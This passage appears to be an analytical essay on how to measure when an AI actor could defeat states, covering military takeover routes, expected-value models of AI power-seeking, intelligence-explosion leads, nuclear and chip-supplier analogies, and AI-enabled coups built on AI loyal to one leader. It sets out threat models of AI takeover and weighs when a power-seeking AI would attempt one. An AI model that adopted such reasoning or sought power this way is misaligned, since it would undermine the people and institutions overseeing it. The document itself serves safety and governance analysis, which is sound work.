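Claims about cyber capability show how much an absolute measure depends on the choice of opponent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. An actor with such an AI might seem able to defeat almost any state.

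In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, recalls being responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most American military equipment has human operators, physical guards and no internet connection, and even the drones need crews to launch them. An AI could therefore be well over a threshold based on the ability to defeat the internet while remaining well below one based on the ability to defeat the US Army.

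Steckler describes three ways AI could overcome a military. It could take over the military's weapons, build its own, or use persuasion or threats to keep the military from fighting. He thinks each approach faces so many obstacles that success is improbable, even if AI could overcome any single obstacle. He is writing about AI that acts against its owners' wishes, but a company using obedient AI would face most of the same obstacles.

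Another essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes to judge the plausibility of each route separately. The combined probability is very sensitive to these estimates. If a route has five steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the route has a 3% chance of success. With three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one works is 9%. If each step has an 80% chance instead, one route has a 33% chance and the three together have 70%. The combined chances would be lower if one obstacle could block several routes, or if a failed first attempt put the army on its guard. Even so, two reasonable people could disagree modestly about each step and end up on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

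Steckler's evidence is strong for today's American military. He also expects it to change slowly, and notes that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and that the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Old equipment is hard to hack, but it is a weakness against an opponent with better weapons, as cavalry was against tanks. His argument is therefore stronger against the first route, in which AI takes over existing weapons, than against the second, in which it builds new ones. A smaller army, or one whose weapons were controlled by software, would also be easier to defeat.

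### Leaving institutions in place but powerless

80,000 Hours distinguishes the seizure of institutions, including by AI-enabled coups, from two slower processes that could make institutions ineffective without anyone defeating the state. One process is economic. Governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but AI progress could be so fast that a vote every few years had little influence on events. In the other process, people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together.

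In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the president proposes to block the company's merger with a competitor. The national AI council, which relies on Apex's systems, then produces economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Apex defeats the president without using force, so a threshold based only on the ability to beat an army would miss this kind of power.

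An absolute threshold can cover the power to override institutions if it specifies the outcomes precisely enough. An actor overrides a court if it can escape a final judgment against it, and overrides an election if it can keep a policy that voters have just elected a government to end. It overrides a regulator if it can hide what the regulator needs to know or ignore its orders. These tests apply only when the institution uses its full legal powers. Otherwise, the threshold would include every company that wins a lawsuit or lobbies successfully, which is common in healthy democracies.

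The probability is much harder to estimate here than in a military case. A coup happens at a particular time, but an actor may weaken a regulator over ten years without any single action that counts as an attempt. Institutions also seldom use all their powers, so a company that keeps winning may be unbeatable or may never have faced a serious effort to beat it. If an AI company's systems persuade most voters to support it, an observer also has to judge whether the company informed or manipulated them.

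### How likely success has to be

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a distinction that can help in choosing p. He calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt would be highly likely to succeed, and "non-easy" if an attempt would be less likely to succeed but still have a non-trivial chance. Saying that an AI "can" take over could mean either, much as someone who "could" rob a shop might have a 99% or a 20% chance of getting away with it.

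The distinction matters because fear of failure deters only actors that might fail. Carlsmith assumes that an AI system weighs its options roughly by their expected value. If q is its chance of success, V the value it places on success, F the value of failure and B the value of its best peaceful alternative, it will make the attempt when qV + (1 − q)F > B. If it values success more than failure, this condition is equivalent to q > (B − F)/(V − F).

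Suppose success is worth 100 to an actor and the peaceful alternative is worth 60. If failure is worth 0, the actor needs more than a 60% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If a severe punishment makes failure worth −300, it needs more than 90%. But if success is almost certain, the punishment hardly matters and the actor will try whenever it prefers success to peace. The calculation also applies to people, and Carlsmith uses the example of an employee considering stealing from her company.

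Arguments that AI will try to take over the world often assume that success would be easy. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith points to Bostrom's example of an AI that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded. This would make sense only if the AI had to give up almost nothing to take over. Carlsmith also distinguishes how easy a takeover is from how many paths to it are available. An actor need not fear failure if takeover is easy, and having many paths lets it avoid anything it is unwilling to do. For example, a general who refused to kill civilians might still seize power if there were a bloodless way to do it.

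Carlsmith gives no numbers, but his distinction suggests two thresholds. At the high one, perhaps 95%, the threat of punishment would no longer protect anyone. Other people's safety would begin to depend on the actor's restraint, or on active efforts to limit its options, at a much lower threshold, perhaps 5% or 10%. He thinks the world may well be able to avoid a single AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, because other powerful AI systems could help to contain it. He expects the weaker kind of vulnerability to be much harder to avoid, partly because those other systems might seek power too. A threshold set at decisive strategic advantage would come too late to prevent this weaker vulnerability.

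Both of these thresholds concern the chance that an attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt can also do great harm. Carlsmith's model assumes that an AI system judges its chances fairly well, but Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that it might not. AI training can produce systems that are excellent at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. Training could also make them tend to seek power even when it serves no further goal. Such a system could competently carry out a series of dangerous actions as part of a plan that had no plausible chance of working. Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive earlier than the danger from AI that seeks power rationally.

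Against the army with AI defences, Birch has only a 5% chance of forcing the government to surrender, but a 70% chance of cutting the army's communications for a day. If Birch's owners, or its AI, mistook the 5% for 60%, they might attack. The government would probably survive, but its army could lose contact with its units during a crisis. Taylor illustrates this possibility with three scenarios, but these are not evidence of how likely it is. A second absolute threshold, based on the chance of serious harm instead of victory, would cover these cases.

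### Whether any capability is absolute

The main objection to absolute measures is that a state's defences also improve with AI, so what an actor can do always depends on what others have. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that could dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Even Bostrom's "superpowers" count as super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith adds that the first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI systems had already changed.

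The objection is correct, but it does not make absolute capability equivalent to a share of the world's AI. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's capability and d the defender's. The chance is 50% whether both are 10 or both are 100. This is the best case for the objection, because the chance of success is the attacker's share of the two sides' combined capability. But even here, the chance does not depend on the world total. If capability is proportional to AI holdings, Birch with 5% of the world's AI has an 83% chance against an army with 1%.

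Defences also do not always improve as fast as attacks. A court needs time to hear evidence, and an election may be years away, however good the government's AI is. If the attacker's capability rises from 10 to 100 while the defence stays at 10, the chance of success rises from 50% to 91%. Better hacking, by contrast, does little to threaten Steckler's helicopters, because they are not connected to the internet. An actor's prospects therefore depend on the particular attack and defence, and one side can be in serious danger even when both have equally large AI holdings.

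A regulator could define the threshold against an opponent fixed at a date, for instance the US armed forces as they were on 1 January 2026. Results from different years would be comparable, but the threshold would become a worse measure of actual danger as the real armed forces changed. If the regulator used the present armed forces instead, the threshold would stay relevant, but an actor could cross it without becoming more capable if the military cut its budget or connected its weapons to a network.

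All three accounts of decisive strategic advantage allow the opponent's capabilities to change over time. For Bostrom, the opponent is the rest of the world at the time the actor has its advantage. Patell and Guest's definition covers rival states and their means of retaliation, and because the advantage must last indefinitely, it also covers whatever those states build later. In the dominance doctrine, the opponent is every adversary, with whatever defences it has when the leader strikes. After the strike, the leader could forcibly shut down all other AI programmes.

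"Absolute" is therefore a misleading word if it suggests a fixed level of AI beyond which an actor is dangerous to everyone. It is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether Birch could disable a particular army. To answer that, an assessor has to know about Birch and the army. How other actors divide the rest of the world's AI matters only if some of them would come to the army's aid.

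## When a lead becomes overwhelming power and when it fades

If an army feared one AI company today, it could buy its defences from another whose AI is nearly as good. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She thinks an intelligence explosion could end this balance even if no company's lead in time grew. When AI speeds up AI research, a few months bring far more progress, so the leader's AI could become vastly better than its rivals'.

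Cotra gives no figures, but the advantage from a lead is easy to calculate. If capability doubles every D months, a company that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. A three-month lead therefore makes a company about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

"Twice as capable" has to mean something countable here, such as twice as much research of the same quality per day. The Epoch Capabilities Index works differently, because its best score grows by addition rather than multiplication, at about 14 points a year. At that rate a three-month lead is worth 3.5 points, or 42 if progress were twelve times as fast. At the faster pace, a rival three months behind Claude Fable 5.2 would have a model that scores 132, only a little above the 127 that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives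 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Suppose again that an attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's capability and d the defender's. An attacker with a three-month lead over its nearest rival has a 54% chance of success against it if capability doubles every year, and 89% if it doubles every month. An army would probably do worse than the rival company, because armies rarely have the newest AI. If the army were a year behind the leader, monthly doubling would give the leader 4,096 times its capability.

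*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares faster technological progress to a slowdown in everything that does not speed up with it, including people and institutional schedules. For example, the US drug regulator has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which is half the time a monthly doubling takes.

### A lead that lasts a year

An eightfold advantage need not be permanent. Suppose the leader's capability doubles yearly until its research takes off, then doubles monthly for a year, and then stops at a physical limit. A rival follows the same path three months later. The lead grows to eightfold during the takeoff, because three months is then three doublings, but it disappears once the rival reaches the same limit.

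| Months since the leader's take-off | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

The rival stays three months behind throughout the first year, so a regulator who measured the lead in months would see no change, even though the lead in capability grows almost sevenfold in three months. The two companies are level again after fifteen months, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop the rival.

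Cotra describes two ways a company with a lead in AI might use it. If the company sold its AI to the government, the police and the military would come to depend on it completely, and an AI that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive would give him control of both. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military. A reader of her essay thought it more likely that the government would take over the AI companies first, which would give the government the same power.

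One remedy would be to keep several companies level with one another. Cotra considers this hard to engineer, and a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The sales rule would leave the leader's technical lead intact but give everyone else, including the army, access to the same model, though not the same amount of compute to run it on.

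### Metrics on which followers catch up

In the table, the rival catches up because progress stops. A rival can also catch up while progress continues if the relevant ability has a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, works out when this happens.

The paper compares a frontier developer, which spends more on training every year, with a developer whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the paper measures effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. It estimates that a dollar buys 1.36 times as much computing power each year, and that better algorithms make that computing power 2.8 times as effective. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year. The frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows 11.4-fold.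 After five years, the frontier developer has 243 times as much effective compute as the fixed-budget developer, and the ratio keeps growing.

Whether performance also diverges depends on the metric. Let P(C) be the performance that effective compute C produces, and assume that P is differentiable and never falls as C rises. Both developers start with C0. The fixed-budget developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the frontier developer's by a factor of b, with b > a > 1. The metric is "meek" if, for every such a, b and C0,

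P(b^t C0) − P(a^t C0) → 0 as t → ∞.

A metric is "meek" if a developer with a fixed budget eventually matches the frontier on it, and "mighty" if some gap always remains, though that gap may stay constant rather than grow.

Every bounded metric is meek, because both developers' compute grows without limit and both approach the same ceiling M, one sooner than the other. P(b^t C0) and P(a^t C0) both tend to M, so their difference tends to zero. For example, a success rate is bounded because it cannot exceed 100%.

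A metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows extremely slowly. The exact condition is P(C)/log log C → 0 as C → ∞. (The theorem also requires the derivative of P with respect to log log C to be eventually monotonic.) To see where the double logarithm comes from, suppose one developer's compute grows tenfold a year and the other's a hundredfold, both starting from 1. After t years they have 10^t and 100^t. The base-10 logarithms are t and 2t, whose difference keeps growing but whose ratio is always 2. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, log 2, or about 0.30. The gap therefore stays constant for a metric equal to log log C and closes for one that grows more slowly.

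The next table adds a success rate for comparison, using the made-up formula 1 − C^(−0.1).

| Year | Fixed-budget success rate | Frontier success rate | Gap in success rate | Gap in log C | Gap in log log C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 37% | 16 points | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 3 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 9 points | 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 99% | 99.99% | 1 point | 20 | 0.30 |

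Squaring compute, C, adds only 0.30 to log log C, so an unbounded metric has to be almost flat to be meek. In practice, checking whether a metric has a ceiling is usually enough to tell whether it is meek.

### The same ability on two scales

That question is harder than it looks, because the same ability can be measured on a bounded or an unbounded scale. After twenty years the two developers' success rates are about one percentage point apart, but the fixed-budget developer fails a hundred times as often. In the earlier example of an attack on 100 nuclear missiles, a 99% success rate per missile left a 63% chance that at least one survived. At 99.99% that chance falls to 1%, so only the attacker with the lower success rate should expect to suffer a nuclear strike. The fixed-budget developer does reach 99.99%, but twenty years later.

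Longer tasks magnify small differences in reliability in the same way. If each step of a job fails independently with probability ε, the longest job a model can finish with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps. At a 50% success rate, a model that fails on 1% of steps can finish a job of about 69 steps, while one that fails on 0.01% can finish about 6,900. Task length is mighty because it has no ceiling and, in the research that the paper cites, rises as a power of training compute. The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the whole job, so it understates what a model that notices and corrects its errors can do.

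Accuracy over a fixed length of work and the length of project a model can complete both matter to users. A programmer who checks an AI's code every few hours wants high accuracy over those few hours and will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will always prefer the expensive model. The same distinction applies to danger thresholds, since some attacks take one clever step and others take thousands of steps.

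### Beating an army and beating each other

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games, gives each player a strength γ. Player i beats player j with probability γi/(γi + γj), as if each player held as many lottery tickets as their strength and a single draw decided the game. This is the same formula as a/(a + d).

Suppose Birch has strength 1,000, a rival called Cedar has 500, and an army has 1. Birch beats the army 99.9% of the time and Cedar beats it 99.8% of the time, but Birch beats Cedar only 67% of the time.

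Both companies cross an absolute threshold of 95%, or even 99.7%, when the army is the named opponent. When Cedar is the opponent, Birch falls far short of both. If Birch then doubles its strength to 2,000, its chance against the army rises only from 99.90% to 99.95%, but its chance against Cedar rises to 80%. An assessor who tested both companies only against the army would miss almost all of this change.

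A player's win rate against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%, but its strength can keep growing. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, but a player who wants to beat other chess programs still benefits from a better computer. In several board games, including Hex and Connect Four, strength rises as a power of training compute. If strength rose in direct proportion to compute, and the ratio of one actor's compute to its rival's tripled each year, two actors that started equal would split wins 75% to 25% after one year and 96% to 4% after three. A smaller exponent would slow this divergence but not stop it. Meanwhile, both actors would become increasingly certain to beat any opponent whose strength stayed fixed.

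Cedar is almost as dangerous as Birch to people whose only protection is the army, but it is also the main obstacle to Birch dominating the world. A threshold meant to protect those people does not need to include the ratio between the two companies, but a test for decisive strategic advantage does.

Some rewards go only to whoever comes first. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a government contract that goes to the model with the best score. Even if two models' scores both converge on 100%, the one slightly ahead at the time wins the contract. Similarly, if two actors look for the same flaw in a bank's software, the one that finds it an hour sooner may get all the money. The paper's framework cannot represent such positional rewards, because P depends on one developer's compute, while a ranking depends on every developer's. Because of luck, a slightly stronger actor might win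 51% of these contests instead of all of them, which Bradley–Terry win rates can express.

### How long catching up takes

Even on a meek metric, the gap first widens and then narrows. The paper illustrates this with two developers, one at the frontier and one with a fixed budget, that start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. It assumes that the length of task the frontier developer's AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months, and that the fixed-budget developer moves along the same curve at about 55% of the speed. With the constants in the published code, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in autumn 2026 and falls below 5 points at the end of 2031. On four-hour tasks, the gap peaks more than a year later, at 47 points. The paper presents these results as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

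By 2032, when the two developers do almost equally well on one-hour tasks, the frontier developer's AI can handle tasks more than a hundred times as long as those its rival's AI can handle. Nearly nine years is also a long time to be weaker, and a theorem about what happens as time goes to infinity would give little reassurance to a state that might lose its independence during those years.

Convergence also requires the follower's effective compute to keep growing, and the paper assumes for simplicity that every developer benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. Real companies keep some discoveries secret, but according to the paper, this only delays convergence as long as shared progress does not stop altogether. That is reasonable for ordinary secrecy, but it may not hold during an intelligence explosion inside one company, because that company would be making most of the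 progress itself and could choose to share none of it. It might also be able to block its rivals' access to chips, which the model does not allow for.

If revenue stops keeping up with the cost of training, frontier developers will have to slow down, and the gap in compute will itself shrink. The result doesn't depend on exponential growth. The paper proves that a metric is meek under exponential growth exactly when it is meek under growth as a power of time (t^b compared with t^a), although catching up takes longer under power-of-time growth.

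The metric therefore determines what a government can hope to achieve with export controls on chips. The controls delay a rival if an ability has a ceiling, but if it has no ceiling, they can keep the rival behind for as long as they remain in force.

### A rival one step behind

Governments that want to win an AI race usually expect winning to give them a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, one of which is that an actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not can take control over them. The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every area of thought. It questions whether winning the race would give the winner complete domination over the losers.

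AGI would probably overwhelm today's armed forces, but it would not necessarily overwhelm a rival that has also been developing advanced AI. When the winner of a race to AGI finishes, its main opponent may be one step behind, with AI that is almost as good and defences built with that AI. Birch, for example, has a 99.9% chance against the army but a 67% chance against Cedar.

If the doubt is justified, losing is much less frightening. The winner could not dominate the other countries, at least if they acted together, and they might catch up in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that without a decisive advantage there is no finish line, so "race" is the wrong word for the competition.

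Being only one step behind is less reassuring when the steps are large. If each step doubles an actor's strength, the leader beats a rival one step behind 67% of the time. If each step multiplies strength by a hundred, the leader wins 99% of the time. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the steps will become very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the world's total research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while AI's cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. Once AI does as much thinking as people do, total research effort starts to grow at closer to AI's pace.

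This reply works only if faster research keeps producing faster progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains this condition using r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the simple model he describes, if r is above 1, AI that improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips progresses faster and faster. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and the explosion dies out.

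Estimates of r may be too high, because companies have measured improvements in their algorithms while also increasing the size of their training runs, and some algorithms work much better at large scale. Davidson gives a hypothetical example. In 2026 a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the smaller scale of 2025, the new algorithms do with 10^25 FLOP what the old ones did with 2.5 × 10^25, so they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller gain is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion, because compute would hardly grow during it. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, but he wants AI companies to publish the data needed to check.

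Recent experience supports the reply only in part. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson responds to METR's findings on AI's contribution to AI research. He says additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. This rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any speed-up. He treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow, because a shortage could still slow progress later.

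Even a very large step would not guarantee domination. The leader would have to act before its rival took the same step and, as in Davidson's argument about national economies, prevent copying. With a three-month lead, it would have to do both in less time than many procurement decisions take, or find a way to delay the rival.

### What OpenAI's pretraining data show

The newest evidence on the pace of progress concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

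*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's measurements of loss on a fixed sample of its own code for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. A three-month lead in pretraining therefore meant a loss about 0.006 lower before the change and 0.039 lower after it, which is a small example of Cotra's argument about leads.

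However, a sevenfold change in loss is not a sevenfold change in capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. The two measures also accelerated at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling slowly.

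In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated from 19 open-weight reasoning models that capability rises by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index even when pretraining loss stays the same. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improve. The figure may not hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a regulator who judged an actor's lead by pretraining loss alone would miss about half of the relevant progress.

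The data also do not show that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. This would produce a sharp bend in the curve even if AI did not speed up AI research. gw does not insist that this explanation is true, only that others have to do better. It fits the timing well, since OpenAI's president described the model released around the bend as the product of two years of research. If it is right, the steep fall will end once OpenAI has used up its backlog, so another year of data should help to test it.

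The bend may also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. He thinks comparing companies is a more serious problem, because differences in training data and in how text is divided into pieces change the score. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026, but subtracting one company's loss from the other's would not reliably measure the lead between them.

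A company can also speed up without pulling ahead of its rivals. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that this put it in front. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, the method gave OpenAI a lead for about a year, until Anthropic used it too.

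## Cases where share and power come apart

A lead can last for years without giving its holder much power over anyone. The United States owned every atomic bomb in the world from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. That was a 100% share and a four-year lead, whereas the leading AI companies are only months apart.

### A monopoly on a dozen bombs

*The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that the American stockpile contained fewer than a dozen uranium and plutonium bomb cores in 1946. For a time it seemed that technical problems would force a partial shutdown of the reactor that made the plutonium. In early 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile that year.

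A month after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States had material for one or two bombs, but the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. By 1947 the estimated requirement was about 400. The lowest estimate, from a 1945 study cited in Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, was that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs, more than three times the 1946 stockpile.

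The bombs also had to reach their targets. American bombers could strike Moscow only from airfields in Britain or further east. The B-36, which had a range of 10,000 miles, entered service in June 1948. But it was so unreliable that the Air Force did not consider it fully operational until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948 or from building its own bomb. It also did not stop the Chinese Communists from taking Beijing, Nanjing and Shanghai in the first half of 1949. The Soviet army never invaded Western Europe, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without a war. Fear of the bomb may have contributed to both, but Stalin may never have intended to invade, and an airlift had kept Berlin supplied.

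One American argument at the time was that the US monopoly on the atomic bomb might even be a handicap in negotiations over international control. The reasoning was that the country was tired of war and unlikely to attack anyone, so other countries already had some protection and little reason to make concessions.

The Americans also didn't know how long their lead would last. They spent heavily on predicting when other countries would get the bomb, and those predictions shaped policy throughout the government. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that the Soviet test still surprised everyone, including people whose forecasts had been roughly right. OpenAI's rivals face a similar problem when they try to judge any lead it has from its released models.

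Two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and a dozen could have devastated a small country. But a dozen gave the United States little prospect of defeating the Soviet Union, which was vast and had a huge army. An absolute measure can capture this difference because it is defined against a particular opponent, whereas the American share of atomic bombs is 100% in both cases.

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. That was more than 2,600 times the 1946 stockpile, but the American share of the world's warheads had fallen below 100%, and the Soviet Union could retaliate. A measure based on share would rate the United States as most dangerous in 1946, even though its weapons could destroy far more in 1967.

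### Suppliers that take orders from governments

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a stage in the production of AI chips. Any of them could severely damage the AI industry by refusing to sell, yet governments regularly restrict whom they can sell to. ASML has never sold its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the exports. In 2020, new American rules forced TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to stop making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers.

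These companies are weak against governments partly because their power lies in refusing to sell. A supplier that stops selling loses revenue at once, while its customers can keep using the chips they already have. It also has no police or army to protect its factories, and its own government can compel it to resume sales.

The other reason is that a supplier's large share is a share of sales. A company that makes 80% of the world's new AI chips and sells all of them has no compute of its own. If it kept a tenth of its output every year, its share of the world's compute would approach 8%, which is more than the 5% with which Birch, the hypothetical company from the first section, could disable an army. A regulator that watched only the chip market would see little change.

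The American and Dutch governments have used the suppliers' dominance to slow China's progress in AI, which they could not have done if fifty companies in twenty countries made the same products. Under a threshold based on market share, ASML would count as the dangerous actor, but the power to deny China its machines belongs mostly to the governments that can restrict its exports.

Space launch may soon provide another example. In a Forethought podcast in November 2026, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They asked whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability for space dominance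 but hold back from using it. As with the atomic bomb, judging how much power that share would bring requires working out what the rockets could do against a rival that fights back.

### The share needed falls as AI improves

Algebra helps show whether these cases refute share thresholds. Let T be the total capability of the world's AI, s an actor's share of it, and K the capability the actor needs to defeat a specific opponent. The actor can win if sT is at least K, so it needs a share of at least K/T. If K is 100, the required share changes with T as follows.

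| Total capability of the world's AI (T) | Share needed to defeat the opponent |
|---|---|
| 50 | Impossible, even with 100% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% |

The United States in 1946 was in the first row. If it needed 400 bombs and the world had twelve, even all twelve would have been too few. A fixed threshold of a 50% share would be too strict in the first row, right in the second and far too lax in the other two.

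This is a serious objection to the claim that a large share is dangerous in itself, but share still affects timing. If Alder has 60% of the world's AI and Birch has 5%, Alder has twelve times as much. If the total doubles every year and the shares stay the same, Alder becomes able to defeat the opponent 3.6 years before Birch does, because 2^3.6 is about 12. A government that expects AI to become very powerful therefore has reason to watch Alder now, even if Alder's AI can only draft letters.

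The argument depends on Alder keeping its share until the technology matures. The United States didn't keep its share of atomic weapons, since the Soviet Union had the bomb well before the American arsenal reached its full size. The chip suppliers may not keep theirs either. But AI might go from weak to strong much faster than atomic weapons did. Every additional bomb required more uranium or plutonium, whereas the owner of a finished AI model can copy it immediately and run it on all the compute the owner has. An AI company with a four-year lead would therefore probably not need those years to produce more copies.

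A fixed share threshold would be exactly right if the opponent's defences improved as fast as the world's AI, because K would then grow in proportion to T and the required share would stay constant. In practice, some opponents will improve much more slowly than others, and a government may be among the slowest.

### Why a coup might not need a large share

An actor's most vulnerable opponent may be its own government. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They take no position on how many leaders would want to. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, a level AI had not reached in 2025.

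Powerful people still depend on others. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, resign, strike or warn the public. If AI could do all of their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

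The largest AI company could have between one million and ten billion AI workers by 2030, if AI gets as much out of each calculation as the human brain does. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the company will by then have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, which could perform about 10^23 calculations a second. A human brain performs somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17, and dividing the chips' total by those two figures gives the range. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end, or even more, is likelier. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would also do thirty days of human thinking in a day.

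A company with 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 could have a modest share of the world's AI compute. The world total was about 20 million at the end of 2025. If it triples every year, it will reach 1.6 billion by the end of 2029, and the company will have about 6% of it. If the total only doubles every year, the company will have 31%, with an AI workforce of the same size.

The report identifies three conditions that would make a coup more likely.

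**AI loyal to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. AI systems would not be loyal to one person by default, and the public would probably press for military AI that follows the law. But even leaders who aren't considering a coup have reasons to want obedient AI. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify, because leaders have legitimate authority and laws can be unclear. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival country. The maker trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

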